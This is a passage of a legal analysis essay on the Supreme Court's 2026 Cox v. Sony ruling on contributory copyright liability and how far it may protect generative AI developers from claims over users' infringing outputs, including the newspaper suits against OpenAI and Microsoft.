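# Cox v. Sony as a defense for generative AI developers against secondary copyright liability

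## What the Supreme Court decided in Cox v. Sony

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* partly answers the old question of when a company is liable for copyright infringement by people who use its service. Record companies and music publishers had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving many accounts that were used to share songs illegally. On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways.

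The case did not involve artificial intelligence. But developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a user's prompt) face similar claims, because users can prompt a model for material that copies a protected work. Some lawyers now argue that *Cox* shields developers from liability for what those users do. Whether they are right depends on the exact terms of the test and on which kind of liability the copyright owner alleges.

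### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

The Copyright Act gives copyright owners exclusive rights, including the rights to copy their work, distribute it and perform it in public. Anyone who does one of these things without permission commits direct infringement, unless an exception applies. The best-known exception is fair use, a statutory defense that permits some unlicensed uses. Direct liability requires neither knowledge nor intent, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). Someone who scans a novel and sells the scans is therefore a direct infringer even if they believed the copyright had expired.

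Secondary liability is liability for an infringement that someone else committed. Contributory liability, one of its two forms, falls on a party that helps or encourages the infringer. For example, if a shop rents out camcorders and advertises them for filming new releases off the cinema screen, the customers who do this are the direct infringers, and the shop is contributorily liable.

A party is vicariously liable if it can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it did not encourage the infringement. The usual example is a dance hall. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Cox's appeal, borrowed it from a 1963 case in its 2024 opinion, which is printed in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. If the band plays songs without a license, the proprietor is liable because he controls the premises and the music brings in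 paying customers. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and does not supervise his tenants is not liable when one of them infringes at home.

Judges developed both forms, neither of which Congress expressly wrote into the Copyright Act. Ochoa traces the lower courts' standard formula for contributory liability to a 1971 ruling of the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York. Under that formula, a party is liable if it knows of the infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. The last part of the formula gave rise to the material contribution theory, under which a party is liable if it knows of an infringement and supplies something that materially helps it. The music companies' case against Cox rested largely on that theory.

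### The Betamax and Grokster precedents

The Supreme Court had two modern precedents of its own to work with. In the older one, *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Sony was the defendant. Universal and Disney had sued over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because viewers used it to tape their films and programs off the air. They wanted money from Sony and a court order to stop it from making and marketing the machine.

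Surveys by both sides showed that most owners used the recorder mainly for "time-shifting", or taping a program to watch once at a more convenient time and then erase. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the nine Justices, found time-shifting lawful on two grounds. Many copyright owners, including the big sports leagues and the makers of religious and educational programs, did not object to it. And where an owner did object, taping at home for private viewing was fair use. Because the recorder had a substantial lawful use, selling it to the public did not make Sony a contributory infringer.

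Stevens took the rule from patent law, under which selling a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with lawful uses, has long been insufficient to make the seller liable for buyers' infringement. He worried that liability would give copyright owners control over a machine they had not invented. Universal and Disney together held well under a tenth of the television market, yet a win for them would have affected viewers of everything else. Under his rule, a product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses", whether or not its lawful use is widespread. Stevens declined to say how much lawful use would count as commercially significant, since time-shifting met the standard on any reading.

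The decision was close. Ochoa, relying on earlier work by the law professor Jessica Litman, says the Justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but the result reversed when Justice O'Connor changed sides.

The second precedent is *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), which FindLaw reproduces. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people exchange files directly between their computers, and people used it mostly for copyrighted music and films. The software also had lawful uses, and a lower court had read the Betamax case as protecting any such product. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a company that distributes a device in order to promote infringement is liable when users infringe, even if the device also has lawful uses. Clear statements or other affirmative steps must show that purpose. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing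 service that copyright owners had sued. The Court threw out the judgment in the companies' favor and sent the case back.

Justice Souter's opinion in *Grokster* also read the Betamax case narrowly. In his view, the 1984 rule stopped courts from inferring a bad purpose merely from the nature of a product and the seller's knowledge that some people would misuse it. Courts could still consider other evidence of purpose, and he wrote that the rule was never meant "to foreclose rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law". Two decades later, in *Cox*, the Justices disagreed about how much that last remark left open.

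### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox serves about 6 million subscribers. Each account has its own IP address, a number that identifies a connection on the internet, but a whole household, coffee shop or dormitory may share one address. The U.S. Supreme Court emphasized that Cox can match an address to an account but cannot tell which person at that address did what.

The music companies hired MarkMonitor to watch file-sharing networks. When its software detected someone uploading or downloading a copyrighted song, it traced the activity to an IP address and sent a notice to the user's internet provider. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 of these notices in 2013 and 2014.

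Cox ran what amounted to a thirteen-strike policy. It ignored the first notice about an account and sent the subscriber a warning after the second. Further notices led to temporary suspensions, which at first lasted until the subscriber responded to the warning and later until the subscriber phoned. After the thirteenth notice, Cox might close the account permanently. According to the Fourth Circuit, Cox also limited how many accounts it would suspend in a day, reset the count to zero for customers it had terminated and then taken back, and capped the number of notices it would accept from the record industry's trade association, eventually at 600 a day.

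During the period at issue, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. The jury also saw internal messages, including one in which an employee proposed giving a repeat infringer another chance and noted that "he pays 317.63 a month". Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. The Supreme Court cited that figure, which comes from Cox's own brief, alongside the 32 terminations. It did not decide which gave the truer picture, and the test it adopted did not require it to.

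Cox could not use the safe harbor defense that Congress wrote for internet providers in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The safe harbor protects a provider only if it has reasonably implemented a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. In an earlier lawsuit covering the same period, the Fourth Circuit had found that Cox's policy did not meet this requirement.

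### The verdict, and what the Fourth Circuit did to it

After a twelve-day trial, the jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works. It also found the infringement willful. Copyright owners may ask for statutory damages, a sum per work that they need not tie to any proven loss. For willful infringement, that sum ranges from $750 to $150,000 per work, so the jury could have awarded between about $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. It awarded $1 billion, or $99,830.29 per work.

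In February 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld one half of the liability verdict but reversed the other half, on vicarious liability, because Cox had not profited from the infringement itself. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox would have collected the same amount if they had all stopped infringing. The music companies pointed out that about 13% of the traffic on Cox's network was file-sharing between users, nearly all of it infringing, and that the heaviest infringers tended to pay for more expensive plans. The court rejected this argument because the companies had not shown that any customer chose Cox, or paid it more, in order to infringe.

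The Fourth Circuit affirmed on contributory liability. It reasoned that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable in itself. It drew a comparison from criminal law, where lending a friend a hammer is innocent unless you know he will use it to break into a cash machine. Cox objected that a notice about past infringement does not prove that the same subscriber will infringe again. The judges refused to consider this serious objection because Cox had made a different argument in the trial court. The finding that Cox had the necessary knowledge survived partly for that reason.

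The appeals court vacated the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages. The jury had given a single figure for both theories of liability, and after one theory failed, the judges could not be confident that it would have picked the same number. Accounts that say the appeals court affirmed the $1 billion judgment are wrong. The patent-law commentator Dennis Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, is also slightly imprecise in writing that the Supreme Court reversed the billion-dollar verdict, because only the finding of contributory liability remained for it to reverse.

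The Supreme Court granted Cox's petition on contributory liability and denied the music companies' petition on vicarious liability. Cox thus kept its win on the vicarious claim, but the Court has not ruled on how far vicarious liability reaches.

### The test for contributory liability

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, began by observing that the Copyright Act does not expressly make one party liable for another's infringement. Congress usually says so when it wants to impose that kind of liability. The U.S. Supreme Court had recognized some forms of secondary liability anyway, but Thomas was "loath to expand such liability beyond those precedents".

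From there he reached the rule. Contributory liability requires proof that the provider meant people to infringe with its service, and a copyright owner can prove that intent in one of two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. Thomas's model is *Grokster*, where the companies marketed their software as a tool for infringing.
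- The provider's service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". Here the model is the Betamax case, where the machine passed because it had such uses.

Either promoting infringement or tailoring a service to it is enough for liability, so a provider that promotes infringement can be liable even if its service has many lawful uses. Cox had done neither. The music companies had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, and its contracts forbade it. Thomas also counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as signs that it had discouraged infringement. Cox's service was not tailored to infringement because people use internet access for many things besides piracy.

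That left knowledge, on which the Fourth Circuit had relied, and Thomas held that knowledge alone cannot support a claim. He cited three precedents. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the Court had found the producer of an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur* liable because he advertised the infringing use, but had remarked that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's plans would not be enough. In the Betamax case, the Court had rejected liability for selling equipment that customers might misuse. And in a footnote in *Grokster*, it had said that failing to take steps against infringement was not enough. The footnote supports Thomas a little less firmly than his quotation suggests, because it applies only "in the absence of other evidence of intent", a qualification that the Fourth Circuit had quoted and Thomas left out.

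Thomas found support for the two routes in patent law, which, unlike the Copyright Act, spells out secondary liability. Inducement corresponds to 35 U.S.C. 271(b), which makes anyone who actively induces patent infringement liable as an infringer. Tailoring corresponds to 271(c), which imposes liability on anyone who sells a component knowing that it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement, unless it is a staple article with substantial noninfringing uses. Crouch sees this as a continuation of the Court's decades-old practice of borrowing from the patent statute to fill the gap in the copyright statute.

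Ochoa is much less comfortable with it. Earlier cases had established that each route leads to liability, but the word "only" is new. He finds no real argument for it in the opinion, and no discussion of congressional intent, policy, or the material contribution theory that appeals courts had applied for over fifty years. For the two routes, the Court cites Justice Ginsburg's concurring opinion in *Grokster*. She wrote it for three Justices, never used the word "tailored", and did not suggest that her list was complete.

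Ochoa's more practical objection is that services differ from products. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not know which buyers would infringe. A service provider deals with its users month after month and may learn exactly which accounts are infringing. The 1984 opinion lends this some support, because Stevens stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale, and distinguished cases in which the parties had an ongoing relationship. Thomas extended the rule from products to services without discussing the difference. The criticism seems sound, but the rule is still binding, and Ochoa himself grants that it is clear and should be fairly easy for lower courts to apply.

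On April 6, 2026, less than two weeks after deciding *Cox*, the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court's ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told that court to reconsider in light of the decision. Copyright owners have also brought material contribution claims against AI developers, and those claims are now subject to the same test.

### Nine votes for Cox, seven for the test

SCOTUSblog's page on *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records the vote as 9–0, but the Justices were unanimous only that Cox should win. Seven agreed on the test, enough to make it law: Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas, Alito, Kagan, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, accepted the result but rejected the reasoning.

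She agreed that contributory liability requires intent, and that Cox had neither induced infringement nor offered a service fit for nothing else. But she disputed that these are the only ways to prove intent. Neither precedent set that limit, and *Grokster* expressly left room for other fault-based rules from the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. She pointed to aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong, intending it to succeed. She considered the music companies' material contribution theory a version of it.

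Aiding and abetting still requires intent, but intent can sometimes follow from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, may count as intending the shooting even without wanting it. But the knowledge has to be specific, a requirement Sotomayor drew from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that hosting a terrorist group's posts did not make social media platforms liable for the group's attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it refused to hold gun makers liable for cartel violence. On the facts alleged, the gun makers knew that some dealers were selling illegally but not which ones.

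Cox's knowledge was limited in the same way. It could tell from a notice which connection someone had used, but not who that person was. In a family home, it might be any member of the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to hospitals, military bases, university housing and small regional internet providers with thousands of customers of their own, where it was even harder to tell from a notice who was responsible. Sotomayor concluded that the evidence showed, at most, indifference rather than intent.

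The disagreement between Sotomayor and the majority made no difference to Cox, but it would matter to a provider that knew more about what its customers were doing. Sotomayor gave the example of an internet provider that sells a connection to a company it knows runs a website containing only pirated works. The provider faces no liability under the majority's rule, she wrote, but it might under hers.

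### What remains of the safe harbor

The music companies also relied on the DMCA. Section 512 shields internet providers from secondary liability if they meet conditions that include terminating repeat infringers. The companies argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer that shield if providers faced no liability for continuing to serve known infringers.

Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defenses, and that a new defense does not imply that the conduct it covers was unlawful. Under section 512(l), a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor "shall not bear adversely" on its argument that it did not infringe.

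Sotomayor thought that this missed the purpose of the bargain. In 1998 nobody knew how far secondary liability might reach online, and Congress used that uncertainty as an incentive, offering safety to providers that took reasonable steps against piracy. By removing the threat of liability, she wrote, the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the provision would do nothing from then on under the rule he was asking for. It also wouldn't help a provider that did promote infringement or design its service for it, since such a provider could hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against infringers. She added that Cox was now free to drop its warnings and suspensions.

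Her charge looks right for companies that only carry traffic, as Cox does. Thomas did not really rebut it, because he showed that the safe harbor does not create liability, not that it still protects these companies from any. But section 512 covers more than carriers. Ochoa lists four protected activities: providing connections, storing material temporarily to speed up access, hosting what users post, and indexing or linking. A company that hosts users' files can also face direct and vicarious claims, neither of which requires intent, and the safe harbor for hosts protects against those too. To keep that protection, a host must promptly remove infringing material when a copyright owner reports it. Ochoa therefore expects hosts to continue their takedown procedures much as before.

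## The argument that the ruling protects AI developers

Justice Thomas wrote the *Cox* test for any "provider of a service", and a company that lets subscribers use an AI model over the internet provides one. On the day of the ruling, the law firm Quinn Emanuel advised in a memo, *Today’s Decision in Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), that new generative AI tools probably neither induce infringement nor count as tailored to it, unless other facts suggest otherwise.

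Two commentators have since made the argument to a wider audience. Daniel Lyons, a Boston College law professor, writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Corynne McSherry is the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Both supported Cox before the ruling. Lyons (2024), in *Broadband Providers Should Not Be Liable for User Copyright Infringement*, urged the Supreme Court to take the case and called the decision against Cox harmful to the public interest. EFF filed a brief supporting Cox and, after the ruling, pointed out that the Court had adopted the structure its brief proposed, which came from patent law.

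### What Lyons and McSherry argue

In *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, Lyons (2026) points out the irony that Sony lost to Cox under a rule Sony itself had won 42 years earlier. The Betamax case created the rule, which protects makers of copying equipment, and the Court applied it to an internet provider in Cox. Lyons says the rule covers "dual-use technologies", which have both lawful and unlawful uses. Under this rule, which commentators often call the dual-use test, providing a tool with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the provider liable for what users do with it.

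The article, published on April 6, discusses AI in a single paragraph. Lyons thinks the decision probably does not affect the lawsuits over training, in which copyright owners accuse developers of direct infringement for copying their works to build a model. He thinks it matters more when users independently use the finished model to write derivative stories, or to make images and videos of copyrighted characters. He considers developers "unlikely to face contributory liability" for this unless there is evidence that they designed or marketed the system for that purpose.

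McSherry gave an online interview on July 15 to Drew Clark, the chief executive of the news site Broadband Breakfast. The site's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that she praised the test as clean and predictable for businesses and the people who rely on them. In her view, the test reaffirmed a decades-old principle that the provider of a general-purpose tool is not liable for every misuse of it.

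McSherry counted roughly 100 copyright suits against AI developers and divided their claims into two groups. Copyright owners object either that developers copied their works for training or that large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) are infringement engines that turn out competing works. She called the infringement-engine claim a secondary liability theory and said that *Cox* directly undercuts it. LLMs "do all kinds of things," she said, and "are not infringement machines."

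That division is useful but slightly oversimplified. A copyright owner who complains about a model's output may be claiming that the developer helped users infringe, which is a secondary claim, or that the developer itself made the infringing copy, which is a direct claim and does not depend on intent. If the competing works copy nothing protected, they do not infringe, though owners may still cite the competition when they argue that training was not fair use. *Cox* helps the developer only against the secondary claim.

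### The argument in steps

Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or its service is tailored to infringement.
2. When someone prompts a model for a copy of a protected work, the user commits the infringement.
3. The model has substantial lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement.
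4. The developer did not promote infringing uses or design the model for them, so it did not induce the infringement.
5. The developer is therefore not contributorily liable.

Suppose a woman pays a monthly fee to use an image model on its developer's website. She asks for a studio's cartoon character riding a bicycle, gets a recognizable picture, and sells T-shirts printed with it. The studio sues the developer for contributory infringement.

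Under this argument, the studio loses. The customer asked for the picture and sold the shirts, so she is the infringer. Other customers use the same model for birthday cards, product mock-ups and original illustrations, so it has substantial lawful uses. If the developer never advertised the studio's characters and its terms forbid infringement, it did not encourage her to infringe. Even a letter from the studio warning the developer about this customer would not change the result, because knowledge alone no longer establishes liability.

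The result could change if the developer had run an advertisement showing the character, since that might be inducement. The studio would have no claim if the customer had borrowed only its general style of drawing, because copyright does not protect style. Anderson (2026), a student note in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*, makes this point about the trend of AI pictures in the style of the animator Hayao Miyazaki.

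The step about lawful uses is the safest of the three factual steps for a general-purpose model. Anderson notes that Justice Breyer was satisfied in *Grokster* by evidence that about 10% of the files exchanged were lawful, and expects a far larger share of AI output to be lawful.

Clark objected that it "strains common sense" to call the user the infringer when the model has the "repository of data". McSherry answered that people use all kinds of tools to make copies, and the person who supplied the tool is not responsible for that. Her answer assumes that the user makes the copy and the model is only a tool, which is what Clark was questioning. A Betamax owner recorded a program that a broadcaster had sent out, whereas the customer in the example supplied only a sentence, and the character's appearance came from the developer's model. *Cox* does not settle whether this makes the developer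 the one who copies, which is a question about direct infringement.

Lyons would count against a developer evidence that it designed its system for infringement. However, the Court's tailoring test depends on whether the service is capable of substantial lawful uses, not on what its designers intended. A model that can draw birthday cards meets that test even if somebody at the company hoped it would also attract fans of a particular studio. Evidence of intent would therefore matter mainly as proof of inducement, and only if a court accepted that building a feature can be one of the "specific acts" by which a company encourages infringement.

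### From a product sold once to a continuing service

Lyons's most important claim for AI is that *Cox* confirms that the protection given to the Betamax, a product sold once, also covers internet-based services, even when the provider's ongoing relationship with its users could, in theory, let it monitor and control what they do.

Most popular AI models are services of this kind. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can record requests, block some of them, check the results before the customer sees them, and close accounts. Releasing a model that people download and run on their own machines is much closer to selling a video recorder, because the developer may never learn what they do with it.

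Before *Cox*, lawyers could reasonably see hosting as a weakness in the Betamax defense. In a note finished before the Supreme Court ruled, Anderson concluded that the defense might protect developers "only if they lack an ongoing relationship with their users" and do nothing else that shows an intent to induce infringement. Anderson thought that groups that had told the Copyright Office to treat AI systems like video recorders had left out these limits.

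Developers' relationship with their users threatened them in two ways. First, it could support a contributory claim. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the *New York Times* proceed with one against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Anderson, the judge relied on the material contribution theory and stressed the companies' ongoing relationship with their users at the time of the alleged infringement. Second, the relationship could support a vicarious claim, which depends on supervision and profit. Anderson pointed out that OpenAI's terms let it suspend or terminate users' access, which suggests that it can supervise them, and that many users pay a subscription.

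Lyons has a good answer on contributory liability, which is that Cox won even though it had the kind of continuing relationship with its customers that Sony lacked in 1984, including the power to disconnect them. The Court could hardly have reached that result if such a relationship and the power to end it were enough for contributory liability. Even Ochoa, who objects to extending the rule from products to services, accepts that the ruling extends it.

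The ruling also eases a problem that troubled Anderson. Under the older cases, a developer that monitored its model after release took on more legal risk than one that did not, so the law seemed to reward carelessness. After *Cox*, a developer that filters requests for cartoon characters can cite the filter in its defense, as Cox could cite its warnings and suspensions, at least against a contributory claim.

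An AI developer usually knows more than Cox did. Cox did not know who was using a subscriber's connection, whereas a hosted model receives the user's request and produces the picture. Under the majority's rule this difference should not matter, because even specific knowledge is not intent, but it might matter under Justice Sotomayor's approach. A lower-court judge who wanted to confine *Cox* to companies that merely carry data would probably begin with this difference.

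Lyons's article never mentions vicarious liability, although Anderson had treated it as the main danger of an ongoing relationship and the Supreme Court did not change it. Copyright scholars expect it to become more important. *IPSC Breakout Session 1 Copyright Secondary Liability* (Tushnet, 2026) reports an August panel at which the law professor Pamela Samuelson predicted pressure on vicarious liability, and on the rules about whose act counts as making a copy, now that contributory claims are harder to win.

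### How ready-made is the defense?

Broadband Breakfast introduced its report on the McSherry interview by saying that *Cox* gives AI developers "a ready-made defense against claims that their models are built for infringement". A university's summary of The AI Journal's opinion piece *The Supreme Court just saved AI* describes the ruling as a fortress around the future of AI innovation.

Lyons and McSherry are both more careful. Lyons sets aside the training suits and any system designed or marketed for infringement, and repeats Sotomayor's observation that the decision concerns only contributory copyright claims and does not require intent for every kind of claim against an intermediary. McSherry accepts both of the Court's routes to liability and keeps the training claims separate. She also describes sections 1201 and 1202 of the DMCA as "alive and kicking" in the AI suits. Section 1201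 prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, and section 1202 protects copyright management information, such as the author's name and the license terms attached to a work.

With those limits, "ready-made" is a fair description of the defense against a claim that a developer is liable because it offered a general-purpose model knowing that some customers would infringe, but it is too strong for the lawsuits as a whole. Even against a contributory claim, the defense may depend on facts that come out only when the developer hands over its advertising plans and internal emails.

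Law firms advising clients in the weeks after the ruling mostly agreed with Lyons but gave more attention to that evidence. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (April 15, 2026) accepts that a developer should not be liable merely because some users reproduce protected material with a general-purpose tool. But it lists product design, internal and external messaging, and the way a company presents its service to users as possible evidence of intent. A developer that built a workflow specifically for unauthorized copying would still be at risk. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* compares generative AI to internet access, but makes an exception for a system whose "principal or unavoidable function" is infringement. The word "principal" arguably makes this stricter on developers than the Court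 was, because a service that people use mainly to infringe can still be capable of substantial lawful uses.

Academic opinion is more divided. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) criticize the majority's handling of precedent but support the dual-use rule. Sotomayor objects that a provider could knowingly serve a pirate, and they answer that a power company or a shop that sells ethernet cables could do the same. But they are most confident about companies that only transmit data. They think the ruling leaves questions open for platforms that host content, and they do not discuss AI. A hosted model is more like those platforms than like an ethernet cable, though it may not be much like either.

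Paul Goldstein of Stanford Law School calls the ruling ill-considered in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* (2026). He suspects that the prospect of claims over AI output may have contributed to the Court's caution. But he wrote in April that neither courts nor Congress had yet directly addressed developers' liability for such output, and he thought it would be premature for the Supreme Court to settle the question without a trial record.

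Goldstein also doubts that the inducement test protects technology companies as much as they suppose. In *Grokster*, the Court relied partly on the companies' failure to develop filters. If such a failure can help prove inducement, an AI developer without filters is at some risk. Under the *Grokster* footnote, however, the failure is not enough without other evidence of intent. Goldstein's warning therefore applies most strongly to a developer that has no filters and whose marketing also suggests an intent to encourage infringement.

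Copyright owners have argued for a narrower reading of the decision. Copyright Alliance (2026), a statement from a group that represents creators and copyright businesses, describes it as applying only to internet providers that do not copy, distribute or host infringing material, and do not control or induce such activity. Few hosted AI models would qualify on that reading, which fits the facts of *Cox* but not the Court's language, which covers service providers in general. In *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026), the law professor Zvi Rosen, who drafted a brief on Sony's side, makes the more modest prediction that contributory claims are weaker but still possible. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that publishers could use the test against developers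 by arguing that a model built to write like human authors induces infringement by its purpose.

### Should developers answer for their users?

Lyons thinks the rule is good policy as well as good law. He wants liability to fall on the person directly responsible for the harm, who in the T-shirt example is the customer. A developer liable for her conduct could face enormous damages for a use it did not intend, and that risk may deter companies from building useful things. EFF adds that smaller companies are especially vulnerable. A provider that is liable because it knows generally that some users infringe has a reason to police all its users or withdraw the service.

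Copyright owners answer that suing the person directly responsible is often hopeless. The Authors Guild's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against Copyright Owners in Cox v. Sony* (2026) says that nobody can realistically sue millions of individual infringers around the world, and that companies can profit from infringement while deliberately ignoring it. The Motion Picture Association's statement on the ruling (MPA 2026) quotes *Grokster* in calling secondary liability "the only practical alternative", and adds that the threat of liability had encouraged internet companies to cooperate with copyright owners.

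The difficulty may be worse with AI. The music companies could hire MarkMonitor to watch file-sharing networks, but no outsider can watch what people ask a hosted model to draw. A studio may therefore not learn of the infringement until somebody posts or sells the result, while the developer may have a record of every request. Lyons is right that the customer is more to blame, but his article does not consider that the developer may be able to prevent the infringement far more cheaply than the studio can trace it.

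The Authors Guild shares Sotomayor's view that the ruling has gutted the DMCA's bargain, and it wants Congress to intervene. Lyons replies that Congress can protect companies against the risk that judges will expand liability, and that doing so does not invite judges to expand it. This is a reasonable account of what the statute permits, but it does not explain why a company with no liability to fear would bother to cooperate.

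Anderson and Goldstein each propose a middle position. Anderson would replace the Betamax rule for AI with a test based on product liability law. A developer would be liable if it had passed up a reasonable design or precaution that would have reduced infringement. Courts could consider its filters, its efforts to find weaknesses before release, and its treatment of repeat infringers. Anderson concedes that developers would have to do more under this test, and that judges would struggle to decide what was feasible at the time in such a secretive and fast-moving industry.

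Goldstein proposes that Congress revise the statutory damages provision behind the $1 billion verdict, and notes that a member has already introduced at least one such bill. This proposal is simpler and addresses Lyons's fear of ruinous damages more directly.

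## Claims that a developer knew of users' infringement and did not stop it

The *Cox* defense has worked best against the material contribution theory, which made a party liable for knowingly helping others infringe. In April 2025, a federal judge in New York let newspapers pursue a claim on that theory against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft over alleged infringement by ChatGPT's users. The newspapers dropped the claim three months after *Cox*. They did not argue that an AI developer differs from an internet provider, so the judge did not have to decide whether it does.

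### What the old theory required

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, set out the theory in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025). In the 1971 ruling behind it, *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, the Second Circuit reasoned from the common law, under which anyone who knowingly takes part in another person's wrong is liable along with them. A copyright owner had to prove that:

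1. someone else directly infringed,
2. the defendant knew of the infringing activity, and
3. the defendant materially contributed to it.

The last element was easy to meet, because the defendant only had to have "provided machinery or goods that facilitated infringement". A company that runs a chatbot plainly provides machinery, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not dispute this.

Most of the argument was about knowledge, and the appeals courts disagreed about what kind was required. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required actual knowledge of specific infringements or willful blindness to them. The Second Circuit accepted constructive knowledge, meaning that the defendant had reason to know. There, a general awareness that users might infringe was not enough, but the copyright owner did not have to show that the defendant knew of any particular infringement.

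Suppose a newspaper warns a developer that people are using its chatbot to read paywalled articles, and the developer does nothing. In New York the warning might have been enough to prove knowledge even if it identified no users, but in California the newspaper would probably have had to point to specific instances of infringement.

### How the newspapers' claim survived in 2025

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Eight regional papers, including the New York *Daily News*, followed in April 2024, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit newsroom behind *Mother Jones*, followed in June. All the plaintiffs accused the companies of direct infringement. They also brought a contributory claim as a fallback, to hold the companies liable for helping if a court decided that the user is the infringer when ChatGPT reproduces an article.

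The companies asked Stein to dismiss this claim, and he refused. On the first element, the *Times* had attached more than 100 pages of sample outputs that it said copied its articles, and the *Daily News* papers had attached dozens of examples. The companies relied on a 1998 case in which the legal publisher West complained that a rival's CD-ROMs let users recreate the arrangement of West's printed volumes. West lost because the only person it could show doing so was its own lawyer. Stein thought the newspapers had more than West did, since they also cited widely publicized reports of users getting copyrighted text out of the products.

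That was enough at a stage when a judge must assume the allegations are true, but proving them might have been much harder. When both sides asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in September 2026, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Although this is OpenAI's own count and a close paraphrase can infringe too, it comes to about one log in 830,000.

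Stein relied on four allegations about the companies' knowledge: that they knew they were training on copyrighted works, that the press had reported that users were extracting such works, that OpenAI representatives had spoken of internal disagreements about copyright, and that the *Times* had told the companies that their tools infringed. Together, these alleged facts gave the companies at least a reason to investigate, which satisfied the Second Circuit's standard.

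The companies also argued that their models, like the Betamax, have substantial lawful uses. Stein replied that the Supreme Court had decided the Betamax and *Grokster* cases on a full record, whereas he was deciding only whether the complaints were plausible. That distinction no longer helps a copyright owner who alleges only that a developer knew of infringement and assisted it, because after *Cox* such a complaint fails even if its allegations are true.

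He added that neither case had discussed material contribution. He read *Grokster* as leaving other fault-based theories open, and Justice Sotomayor later read it the same way in her *Cox* concurrence.

Stein also relied on two factual differences. The first was OpenAI's continuing relationship with its users, although Cox had one with its subscribers too. The second was that Sony had not used anyone's television programs to build its video recorder. He compared the AI companies to the film producer in *Kalem*, the *Ben-Hur* case, who had supplied both the infringing work and the means of showing it.

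Cox supplied no songs, so this comparison is harder to dismiss. However, the *Kalem* passage Ochoa quotes emphasizes that the producer "invoked by advertisement" the infringing use and had made the films especially for it. Supplying the work is therefore unlikely to save a contributory claim by itself, though it may help a copyright owner argue that the developer made the infringing copy.

Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, reached the same result that December for Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and PCMag. He repeated his April reasoning on the contributory claim, including that a copyright owner need not show that the defendant knew of specific infringements. He dismissed a separate claim about robots.txt files, which websites use to ask web crawlers to stay away. He also paused the parts of the case about nine newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, to avoid delaying the rest.

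The Supreme Court was already considering *Cox* by then. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, warned that the constructive knowledge standard might soon prove to be legal error.

### How the plaintiffs gave it up in 2026

On June 11, 2026, OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling that a claim fails based on the complaint and answer alone. It argued that the Supreme Court had rejected the theory that knowledge plus material contribution is enough for liability, according to MLex's *OpenAI say newspapers don't have triable US copyright case* (2026). The motion was strong because the allegations that had persuaded Stein in 2025 (the press reports, the internal disagreements and the warning from the *Times*) are evidence of what OpenAI knew, but don't show that it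 encouraged anyone to extract an article.

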